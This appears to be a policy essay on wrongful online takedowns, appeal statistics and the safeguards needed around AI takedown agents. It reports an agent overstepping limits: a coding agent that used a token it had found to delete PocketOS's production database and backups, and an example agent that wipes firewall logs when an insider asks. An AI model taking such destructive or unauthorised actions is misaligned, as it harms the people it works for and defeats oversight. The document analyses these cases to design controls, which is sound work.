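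Uploaders disputed 12.8 million, or 0.51%, of the 2.5 billion Content ID claims YouTube processed in 2025, and won 67.42% of those disputes, according to TorrentFreak's *YouTube Processed 2.5 Billion Content ID Copyright Claims in 2025*. Those who lost and appealed won 75% of the time.

Uploaders often win appeals even though the claimant decides them, partly because the uploader wins if the claimant doesn't respond. Each step also requires more of the claimant, who must eventually sue to keep the video down. In 2025, 10,698 claims reached a counter-notice, and fewer than 1% of those led to a lawsuit. A win therefore doesn't show that the claim was false, because often the claimant didn't think the video was worth the effort.

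Most uploaders do not appeal when a claimant rejects their dispute. In the second half of 2023, claimants rejected 1.4 million disputes, and uploaders appealed only 6% of those rejections. Some who didn't appeal had probably realised that the claim was valid, and others may have feared a copyright strike, which can lead to them losing their channel.

Counter-notices can fail before the claimant sees them. YouTube checks that each one is complete and clearly explains the uploader's right to use the material. It forwarded only 21.4% of those concerning removals in the second half of 2023. Some of the rest were plainly inadequate, such as one from an uploader who thought crediting the owner was enough.

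A good claim can also fail this check, as Samantha Shokin's did. In autumn 2026, YouTube removed her recording of a Bulgarian folk song after a complaint from Media Nov Records. The song is in the public domain, and Shokin had made the recording herself. *How an AI Content Mill Put a Real Musician Through Copyright Hell* (Gault, 2026) reports that YouTube rejected two counter-notices from her and told her to contact the copyright holder, meaning Media Nov. The company didn't answer her emails, and its phone number didn't seem to work.

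Media Nov later withdrew the claim and the video returned, according to IBTimes UK's *AI Music Company Running 500 YouTube Channels* (2026), published a day after Gault's article. Media Nov advertises automated takedowns and AI content recognition, but nobody has shown that software filed this claim.

### Why a high reversal rate is not an error rate

Uploaders won about two-thirds of their Content ID disputes in 2025, and those wins amount to about 0.35% of all claims. The true error rate could be higher than that, because many uploaders with a good case never dispute, or lower, because some claimants let valid claims lapse.

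People who know that a removed video is their own work are much more likely to appeal than people who uploaded someone else's film, so those who appeal are not a random sample of those affected. How strongly this affects the reversal rate depends on how hard it is to appeal. Suppose a platform makes a million removals, 1% of them wrong, and decides every appeal correctly.

| | One-click appeal | Long form and identity check |
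|---|---|---|
| Wrongful removals | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Wrongful removals that users appeal | 6,000 | 1,000 |
| Correct removals that users appeal | 99,000 | 495 |
| Share of appeals that succeed | 6% | 67% |
| Mistakes that remain uncorrected | 4,000 | 9,000 |

The harder process has a much higher reversal rate because it discourages almost everyone with a weak case from appealing, but it also leaves more than twice as many mistakes uncorrected. A platform could therefore lower its reversal rate by making appeals easier, without becoming more accurate, and a regulator would be wrong to treat the lower rate as proof of better moderation. The rate can also fall because reviewers have started rejecting good appeals.

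Comparisons between stages of appeal have the same problem. The outside bodies' reversal rates are higher than the platforms' own 30%, but users who appeal that far may have better cases. An independent review of a random sample of rejected complaints would show how often the platforms' own reviewers are wrong.

### Where there may be no formal appeal

Articles 20 and 21 cover online platforms, but generally not registrars, blocklist operators or companies that only rent out servers. The potter's options therefore depend on who acted against the delivery form.

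| Who acted | Who can object | Where the objection goes | Independent review, short of a court |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stallhouse, if it is large enough | The potter | Stallhouse's complaint system | A certified dispute body |
| Stallhouse's host | Stallhouse | The host's abuse desk | None required |
| The registrar | Stallhouse | The registrar, or sometimes the registry | None required for a phishing hold |
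| A blocklist | Often only the site's verified owner | A separate form for each list | None required |

In the last three rows, the potter may not be able to object directly. The host and the registrar deal with their customer, Stallhouse, so the potter has to persuade Stallhouse to object. Stallhouse might prefer to delete the form, because that ends the problem sooner than arguing about whether it was phishing. The other traders would get their shops back, but the potter would lose a legitimate page without anyone reviewing the decision.

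An appeal can also miss an error if the reviewer considers the wrong question. If the phishing page is real and the registrar suspends the whole domain, a reviewer who checks only whether there was phishing will uphold the suspension. The 3,999 other traders object that the suspension was too broad, and they don't dispute the phishing. They can't make that objection on a form whose only option is "this site is not phishing".

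Informal appeals can be faster than formal ones. PhishDestroy's system cleared the government login page within 90 minutes, whereas a certified body could take three months. But PhishDestroy can change or end its process at any time, and an owner it turns down has no one else to appeal to.

### What waiting costs a small shop

Suppose, with invented figures, that the potter's shop earns an average of €10 an hour after costs, day and night. If it is offline for an hour, most customers will try again later. After a day, many will have bought elsewhere. After most of a week, some regulars will assume the shop has closed, and it may have dropped in search results. In this longest case, assume sales stay a quarter below normal for two weeks after the shop returns.

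| Time offline | Earnings interrupted | Share recovered from returning customers | Lost during the outage | Lost afterwards | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | €10 | 80% | €2 | €0 | €2 |
| 24 hours | €240 | 30% | €168 | €0 | €168 |
| 154 hours | €1,540 | 10% | €1,386 | €840 | €2,226 |

The 154-hour outage lasts 154 times as long as the one-hour outage but costs over 1,100 times as much. The 154 hours are Cloudflare's median for reports about hosted content that its software didn't handle, and are included only for scale because they don't measure appeals. If the outage lasted 65 days, the average for Appeals Centre Europe, the earnings lost during it would alone come to €15,600, and a small shop might go out of business before the decision.

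None of the appeals described here would compensate the owner for these losses. A successful appeal only stops the losses from growing, so its value depends heavily on how soon it succeeds.

### Automated and human appeals compared

Software decides appeals much faster than people do. It is also more consistent in a narrow sense, since the same program can apply the same test to every case, while two moderators may disagree. But the repeat bans at Meta show that a company's decisions can still contradict each other.

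Independence from the first decision matters more. If an appeal runs the same model on the same evidence, it will mostly repeat the original mistake. A different model could do better, especially if it reads the owner's explanation and looks at evidence the first one never saw, such as the potter's past orders. A human reviewer isn't automatically independent either. Ryan's moderator may have seen the accusation before seeing the account, and probably worked under the same instructions as whoever made the first decision.

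Even outside bodies have ties that could affect their judgment. Appeals Centre Europe started with a grant from the trust that runs Meta's Oversight Board, according to Stanford Center for Internet and Society's *What We Can Learn From the First Digital Services Act Out-of-Court Dispute*. That might make it lenient towards Meta, although it criticises Meta openly. But users choose the body and platforms pay the fees, so a body could also attract more business by siding with users.

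No published study appears to compare automated and human appeals directly on the same takedowns, but a company can use both. Suppose software decides each appeal within an hour and restores 60% of the wrongly removed shops, and a person decides the rest correctly after 154 hours. With the losses above, an honest owner's average loss falls from €2,226 to about €892 (60% of €2 plus 40% of €2,226).

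Phishers appeal too, and the software will sometimes restore their pages by mistake. If it restores 5% of the phishing pages whose owners appeal, and each restored page does €2,000 of harm, the average cost is €100 per dishonest appeal. The automated step saves €1,334 per honest appeal, so it is worthwhile if more than about 7% of appeals are honest. This assumes that phishers don't adapt, but once they learned which explanations work, they would copy them, and the 5% would rise.

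The arrangement also depends on letting the software approve appeals but leaving final rejections to a person. If the software's rejection ended the case, as users say happened at Meta, the other 40% of honest owners would never reach the person who could correct the mistake.

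## Designing an agent that may take things down

An appeal can only shorten a wrongful takedown, and the owner has to do most of the work. The operator of a takedown agent can prevent many mistakes, or make them easy to undo, by changing the systems around the agent. Most of these changes don't require a better phishing detector, and several would protect equally well against mistakes by a careless employee.

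In *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), Australia's cyber security centre (ASD's ACSC) and its counterparts in the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom advise organisations to use agents only for "low-risk and non-sensitive tasks". A warning page might qualify, but a domain hold that takes four thousand shops offline clearly doesn't. In August 2026, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) issued interim advice telling organisations to work out how much autonomy an agent needs and not to rely solely on the safeguards built into its model, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems*. This advice is mainly about organisations protecting their own systems, so applying it to other people's websites takes some interpretation.

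### Separating the reporter, the judge and the executor

The agent that investigates a page should not hold the credentials to remove it. The agent should send a structured request to a separate judge, either a program or a person, and another program should carry out only what the judge approves.

Barbieri and colleagues built a boundary of this kind in PocketAgents, a system for defending company networks. Each agent consists of three files: a manifest listing what the agent may request, a prompt with instructions for investigating, and a context file describing the network, including which services are normal. The model ends its investigation with a report in a fixed format. Ordinary software then checks that the report is complete and that the requested action is on the manifest's list, and rejects any report that fails either check. Text planted by an attacker could still mislead the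 model, but it could not add new kinds of action to the list.

The researchers ran 18 simulated attacks. In 13 of them, the agent blocked the attacker's server 26 to 76 seconds after receiving its first prompt. In four, the software rejected the agent's report because the final answer wasn't in the required format, and in one the agent decided not to act. All five of those attacks succeeded, each infecting seven machines and stealing four files. In one of the rejected runs, the model wrote eight reports along the way but left the report out of its final answer. These failures may become rarer as models improve. GPT-5.2 stopped all six attacks it faced, while the older GPT-4o mini stopped two of six.

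Every trial contained a real attack, so the results don't show how often the agent would block something legitimate. The software also doesn't yet check, before it acts, that the target appears in the evidence the agent retrieved. The researchers checked this afterwards and found that every block had hit the right target.

A takedown agent's manifest could list showing a warning page and blocking a single page, but leave out domain holds. According to the news site DIGIT, the NCSC also wants agents to run in sandboxes that restrict what they can reach. But a takedown agent has to send requests out of its sandbox to work, so checking each outgoing request matters more.

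Separating the roles achieves little if the judge reads only the reporter's evidence. The judge should load the page independently, and the executor should check it again just before acting. ASD's ACSC and its co-authors warn that an attacker can exploit an old "allow" decision if software checks permissions only at startup. An old decision can also cause harm without an attacker, as happened at itch.io.

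### A ladder of actions and a scope check

An agent should start with the mildest action that would stop the harm and move to a harsher one only if that fails.

| Action | Who approves it | How it ends |
|---|---|---|
| Warning page that visitors can click through | Judging software | After 24 hours, unless a person confirms it |
| Block on one page | Judging software | After 24 hours, unless a person confirms it |
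| Suspension of one customer's site | One person | After three days, unless a second person confirms it |
| Domain hold, or a block on a shared server or address | Two people, if narrower actions can't stop the harm | After four hours, unless both renew it |
| Deletion | One person, once the owner has had time to object | The owner can recover the material for 30 days |

Before any action, software runs a separate scope check that counts the unrelated people the action would affect. It can look up how many sites share an IP address, consult the Public Suffix List, and compare the target with a list of the operator's own services. If the count is above a limit, or the software can't establish it, the software blocks the action. The check is separate because even high confidence that a page is phishing doesn't show who else would lose service, and so doesn't justify a harsher action.

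This safeguard has unusually good evidence behind it. Sommese and colleagues found that a few heavily shared addresses accounted for nearly all the confirmed damage in Italy. PocketAgents shows that a narrow target can also be more effective. In one trial, the same address carried harmless monitoring traffic and the attacker's signals on different ports (numbered channels). The agent blocked only the attacker's port. Blocking the whole address would also have cut off the monitoring.

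The check has two main drawbacks. Criminals can hide on shared services, where the operator has to rely on narrower tools. The check can also miss shared services that look like one site. A DNS database would show Stallhouse as a single domain, so the software would have to read the site itself to find its thousands of sellers.

A registrar cannot take the actions in the upper rows of the table unless it also carries the site's traffic. For a compromised site, the registrar's mildest useful action is usually to forward the report to the host. If a criminal registered the domain, the scope check should find no honest users, and two people could quickly approve a hold.

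### A second approval for the largest actions

ASD's ACSC and its co-authors want agents to get human approval before high-impact actions, and they say the system's designers or operators, not the agent, should decide when approval is necessary. A rule that calls in a person only when the model is unsure comes close to letting the agent decide. Sending every domain hold to a person avoids this, because the action triggers the review regardless of how confident the model is.

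Cloudflare announced a similar rule after its storage outage. Such a rule should add only modest work because such actions are relatively rare. Cloudflare took 3,310 actions as a registrar in the second half of 2025, or about 18 a day. Even if all had been domain holds, spending ten minutes on each would have taken each approver about three hours a day.

A second approver is a weaker safeguard than it sounds. In an experiment described earlier, people accepted a model's wrong suggestions 61% of the time. If two approvers each did the same independently, both would approve about 37% of wrongful requests. That share might be higher if the second could see that the first had agreed. Software should therefore do the counting, and people should judge whether the harm is real and whether anything milder would stop it.

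### Provisional action

A provisional action starts at once and lapses unless somebody confirms it in time. This puts the burden of acting on the operator, who knows about the block, instead of the owner, who may not. With a 24-hour limit and no renewal, the Italian blocks would have lasted one day instead of most of a year.

The time limit works only if confirming a block requires a new review. If the agent can renew its own block on the same evidence, the block is permanent in practice. The operator also needs enough reviewers. Cloudflare took about 2,260 actions a day against phishing on its hosting services in the second half of 2025. If reviewers missed the deadline for 10% of them, about 226 blocks would lapse every day, most of them presumably on real phishing pages.

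Some people would object to any automatic block, even a short one. In their July 2026 recommendations for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, York and McSherry say that automation should help human moderators, not replace them. Software could flag and prioritize content, while people would interpret context and handle sensitive cases. Read strictly, this rules out the automatic steps in the table. It is a good rule for posts and articles, where context often determines whether something breaks the rules and a day's delay can make a news story worthless. It is less persuasive for a page that sends card numbers to a stranger's server, since judging such a page takes little interpretation.

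### Narrow credentials and recoverable deletion

An agent that finds a powerful credential can do serious damage, as happened in April 2026 at PocketOS, which makes booking software for rental businesses. A coding agent in the programming tool Cursor, running Claude Opus 4.6, came across a mismatch between credentials and tried to fix it by deleting a storage volume at the cloud provider Railway. The volume held PocketOS's live data and recent backups. The agent used an access token that it had found and that PocketOS hadn't realised would permit the deletion, according to founder Jer Crane's account in The Verge's *PocketOS maker says an AI agent “deleted our production database in 9 seconds”*. OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds*, an AI-generated summary, puts the outage at 30 hours.

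A takedown agent that found a registrar's master credential could do similar damage to other people's sites, though the agent in this case was not a takedown agent and nobody had asked it to remove anything.

Railway's *Undoable volume deletes* (2026) describes the token as long-lived and valid for the whole account. A narrower token might have allowed changes to a single test project and expired within the hour. ASD's ACSC and its co-authors recommend credentials that expire when a job is complete, and fresh ones for each high-impact action. A takedown agent's credential could permit one action against one web address for ten minutes. The main drawback is the extra engineering work, though some takedowns would also fail when credentials expire too early.

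Railway already had a safeguard that could have helped. Abdelwahab writes on Railway's blog that people who deleted a volume through the dashboard had 48 hours to change their minds. But deletion through the programming interface, which agents tend to use, was immediate. Another customer had lost a volume on 13 April, and a Railway employee replied in the support thread *Postgress volume lost* (2026) that deletions through the programming interface were permanent and had no grace period. Railway eventually recovered PocketOS's data and extended the 48-hour window to the programming interface, according to Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data back*. Registrars and hosts with takedown interfaces could check whether their own confirmation screens and waiting periods also apply to requests made by software.

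Recoverable deletion suits phishing well, because the operator only needs to make the page unreachable. Keeping a copy takes some storage. Intimate images and child abuse material need stricter rules, since keeping a copy can itself harm the victim or break the law.

The NCSC also wants organisations to be able to shut an agent down in an emergency, according to CIR Magazine's *NCSC: AI agents need emergency shutdown safeguard*. Shutting down a takedown agent stops new requests but does not lift the holds registrars have already imposed, so the operator also needs a way to withdraw every recent request at once.

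### Notice to an address that works

The owner should receive a notice by the time an action takes effect, or beforehand if the action is a domain hold. The notice should include the exact web address, a screenshot, the time, the rule applied and a way to reply. It should go to at least two contacts, one of them outside the affected domain, because a hold also disables the domain's email.

An operator can test these contacts in advance by asking each customer to click a link once a year. It should also test whether customers' replies reach it, since in the itch.io case the reply was reportedly lost.

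Some of these notices will go to criminals, who can use the evidence to improve their next page. The operator can limit this by showing what the page did but not how the software detected it. Honest owners can still answer such a notice, and an owner whose site was hacked can delete the page and fix the security hole.

### Logs, and why a machine's reasons may be wrong

To investigate a mistake, reviewers need to know what the agent saw and did. The log should contain a copy of the page, the versions of the model and its instructions, the request, the approvals and the number of other sites affected. The agent should not be able to change the log. In an example from ASD's ACSC and its co-authors, an insider asks an agent that installs security updates to apply a patch and "clean up the firewall logs". The agent does both because its permissions allow it.

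Operators can also make a log tamper-evident. Each entry includes a hash of the entry before it, so changing an old entry breaks every later link in the chain. Somebody outside the company has to keep a copy of the latest hash, because otherwise the company could rewrite the whole chain unnoticed. Barbieri and colleagues published hashes of their trial records, which lets others check that the files haven't changed. A hash can't show that an entry was true when the software wrote it. Detailed logs are also large, and they may contain personal data that the operator has to protect.

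The log should also keep the agent's stated reasons, but reviewers shouldn't assume that those reasons caused the decision. A language model generates an explanation the same way it generates any other text, so the explanation may not match what produced the decision. In the Doppel system that OpenAI described, one model labelled the item and a different model wrote the justification.

Suppose an agent flags the potter's form mainly because the payment company's address is unfamiliar, but its explanation cites the postal logo because a copied logo is a common sign of phishing. The potter removes the logo, and the agent flags the form again. The Verge advises similar caution about the details of the PocketOS incident because some of them come from the chatbot's own account of what it did.

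Reviewers can test an agent's stated reason for a verdict by changing one feature and running the agent again. If the agent cites a form's logo but gives the same verdict without it, the logo probably wasn't decisive. Reviewers need several runs because an agent can respond differently to identical prompts. Testing five features with ten runs each, at about 44 seconds a run, would take about 37 minutes of computing, which is practical for a disputed case but not for every takedown. A notice to the owner should therefore rely on facts that anyone can check, such as where the form sends card numbers.

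### Corrections, audits and somebody who pays

An operator that shares a label should record who received it and give it an identification number and an end date. If the label turns out to be wrong, the operator sends a withdrawal with the same number to every recipient. This would have helped MeetingTV only if the security vendors had acted on the withdrawal. If a vendor ignores the withdrawal, the label still expires on its end date, unless the vendor's software discards the date. Operators therefore have to renew labels for sites that remain dangerous.

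Any large operator can manage random audits, since reviewing 1,000 takedowns at five minutes each takes about 83 hours. York and McSherry want companies to audit outside vendors as well as their own systems. A postal service could therefore require its takedown vendor to publish an error rate before renewing the contract. York and McSherry also draw on the Santa Clara Principles, a set of content moderation standards that say companies should use automation only when they have "sufficiently high confidence" in its quality and accuracy. Without published figures, outsiders can't tell whether a company meets that condition.

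An operator can also use audit results to decide how much freedom an agent gets. The NCSC's May advice, quoted in Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Publishes Guidance on Securing Agentic AI Use*, was to "start small" and plan for failure. An operator could allow only warning pages at first and add page blocks once audits show a low error rate. It should also be ready to restrict the agent again. Cunningham (2026), in *AI Agents*, notes that human oversight planned before launch may prove excessive or inadequate once a system runs at scale.

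Finally, each takedown needs a named party who must answer for it. The NCSC recommends naming the individuals or groups responsible for an agent's activity, but naming them doesn't compensate anyone harmed by a mistake. Reporters could pay a small fee for each takedown into a fund that does. If 1% of page removals are wrong and each mistake costs €500, the fee would be €5. If one domain hold in 10,000 is wrong and each mistake costs €400,000, the fee would be €40. An operator that cut its error rate to a tenth would need only a tenth of the fee, which gives it a reason to improve. Nobody appears to have tried this with takedown agents, so the evidence for it is much weaker than for scope checks. Individual victims would also have to be exempt from the fee, and penalties for deliberately false reports would still be necessary.

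### One suspected page on a host with 10,000 sites

Suppose a host has 10,000 customer sites on one server with a single IP address. At 02:00, a bank's agent reports that a page on a florist's site looks like the bank's login page.

| Time | What happens |
|---|---|
| 02:01 | The host's software loads the page, saves a copy and puts the chance of phishing at 90%. It also finds 9,999 other sites on the address, so it rules out any action against the server. |
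| 02:02 | It blocks the one page for up to 24 hours, logs the decision, and notifies the florist by email and text message. |
| 09:00 | A reviewer looks at the page and its history before seeing the software's verdict. |
| 09:10, if the page is phishing | The reviewer confirms the block, helps the florist secure the account and sends a dated label to blocklists. |
| 09:10, if the page is genuine | The reviewer restores it, tells the bank's agent that it was wrong and starts a compensation payment. |
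| 02:02 the next day, if nobody has reviewed it | The block lapses. |

The host waits for a person before it sends a label to blocklists, because labels are hard to withdraw. The wait reduces protection only slightly, since the block already keeps visitors away from the page.

Suppose, using invented figures, that a phishing page does €100 of harm an hour, wrongly blocking the florist's page costs €10 an hour, and shutting down the server would cost every other site on it €2 an hour. Over the seven hours until the reviewer arrives, blocking the page prevents an expected €630 of fraud at an expected cost of €7, so waiting for the reviewer before doing anything would be a mistake. Shutting down the server would prevent the same fraud but cost the other customers about €140,000.

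The intruder might respond by adding a new page every ten minutes. An on-call employee could then suspend the florist's whole site, which still affects no other customer. If the intruder had taken over the server and put phishing pages on 300 sites, the fraud would come to €30,000 an hour, compared with about €20,000 for a shutdown. If blocking individual pages no longer worked, two people could reasonably approve switching the server off for four hours.

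### Which safeguard would have stopped which failure

The matches in this table are judgments made in hindsight, since nobody has rerun the incidents with the safeguards in place.

| Failure | Safeguard that would probably have prevented or limited it | Why it might not have been enough |
|---|---|---|
| itch.io lost its domain | A fresh look at the page just before the hold | The registrar might have objected to something else on the site |
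| Cloudflare disabled its own storage service | A scope check covering internal services | The check depends on a complete list of those services |
| Italian providers blocked a Google Drive domain | A scope check | Little doubt for such a well-known domain |
| Italian blocks lasted for most of a year | Provisional action | Rights holders might have renewed blocks without looking |
| Spanish blocks hit unrelated sites | A scope check for shared addresses | Some pirate streams would have stayed up |
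| Vendors reportedly kept blocking MeetingTV | Corrections to every recipient, and labels with end dates | Vendors might have ignored both |
| PhishDestroy reported a government login page | A separate judge who opened the attached scan | PhishDestroy says a person already reviews each report |
| Discord kept banning users its staff had cleared | Random audits comparing bans with reviewers' verdicts | The first users would still have lost their accounts |
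| Google hid shops' pages after allegedly false copyright notices | A judge who checked the sender's identity and claim | Ownership of a design is hard to verify |
| Microsoft's seizure of No-IP's domains cut off customers | Notice to No-IP beforehand | A small trial of the servers would have been a better safeguard |
| A coding agent deleted PocketOS's database | Narrow credentials and recoverable deletion | Little doubt about recovery, though an outage was still possible |

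Scope checks appear most often and take fewer resources to run than most other safeguards, so an operator that can't build everything at once should probably start with them. They would not have helped the government site, because PhishDestroy's report was wrong about the page itself.

### Whether safeguards give attackers time

The main objection to all this is that criminals don't wait for approvals. The NCSC has warned that attackers could "move at machine speed" and that AI can already cut their reconnaissance from weeks to minutes, according to The Record's *Britain plans to build autonomous AI 'Cyber Shield' to defend nation*. In the NCSC's *One does not simply defend agentically*, Dave Chismon argues that defenders can't use AI the way attackers do. He quotes a maxim that attackers' problems are technical while defenders' problems are political. A takedown operator has to answer for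 breaking somebody's website by accident, unlike a criminal, who loses little by it.

The best reply is that reversible action can be fast and fair. Most of the safeguards add almost no delay. A scope lookup takes seconds, and the operator can send the notice and write the log as the block takes effect. If an independent check of the page takes one minute, that is about 0.3% of a phishing page's median lifetime. Only human approval adds a substantial delay, and the ladder reserves it for suspensions, deletions and actions that could harm many people. Darktrace, the security vendor where Cunningham works, similarly says its own product's automatic blocking gives analysts more time to investigate.

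This reply works well for a phishing page that the host can block by itself, but it is weaker when the timing of the outage matters. A Spanish shop that goes offline during a match doesn't get its sales back when the block ends. A one-day block on a news article just before an election could do all the damage that whoever sent the takedown request wanted.

Dishonest reporters can also exploit provisional action. A rival pottery can file a new report each time a block lapses, and no single block will look serious. After a reviewer rejects one report, the next block on the same shop should therefore need a person's approval. Criminals can exploit this rule by provoking a false alarm about a hacked site, then adding the phishing page once the reviewer has cleared the site. An operator could reduce that risk by requiring approval only while the page still matches the copy the reviewer saw.

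The hardest cases are those where no narrow action works, such as a host that ignores every complaint or a pirate stream that will end in two hours and runs on a shared address. The operator must then either let the harm continue or cut off people who did nothing wrong. Cutting them off can be made less unfair with a time limit and a compensation fund, but it still harms them.
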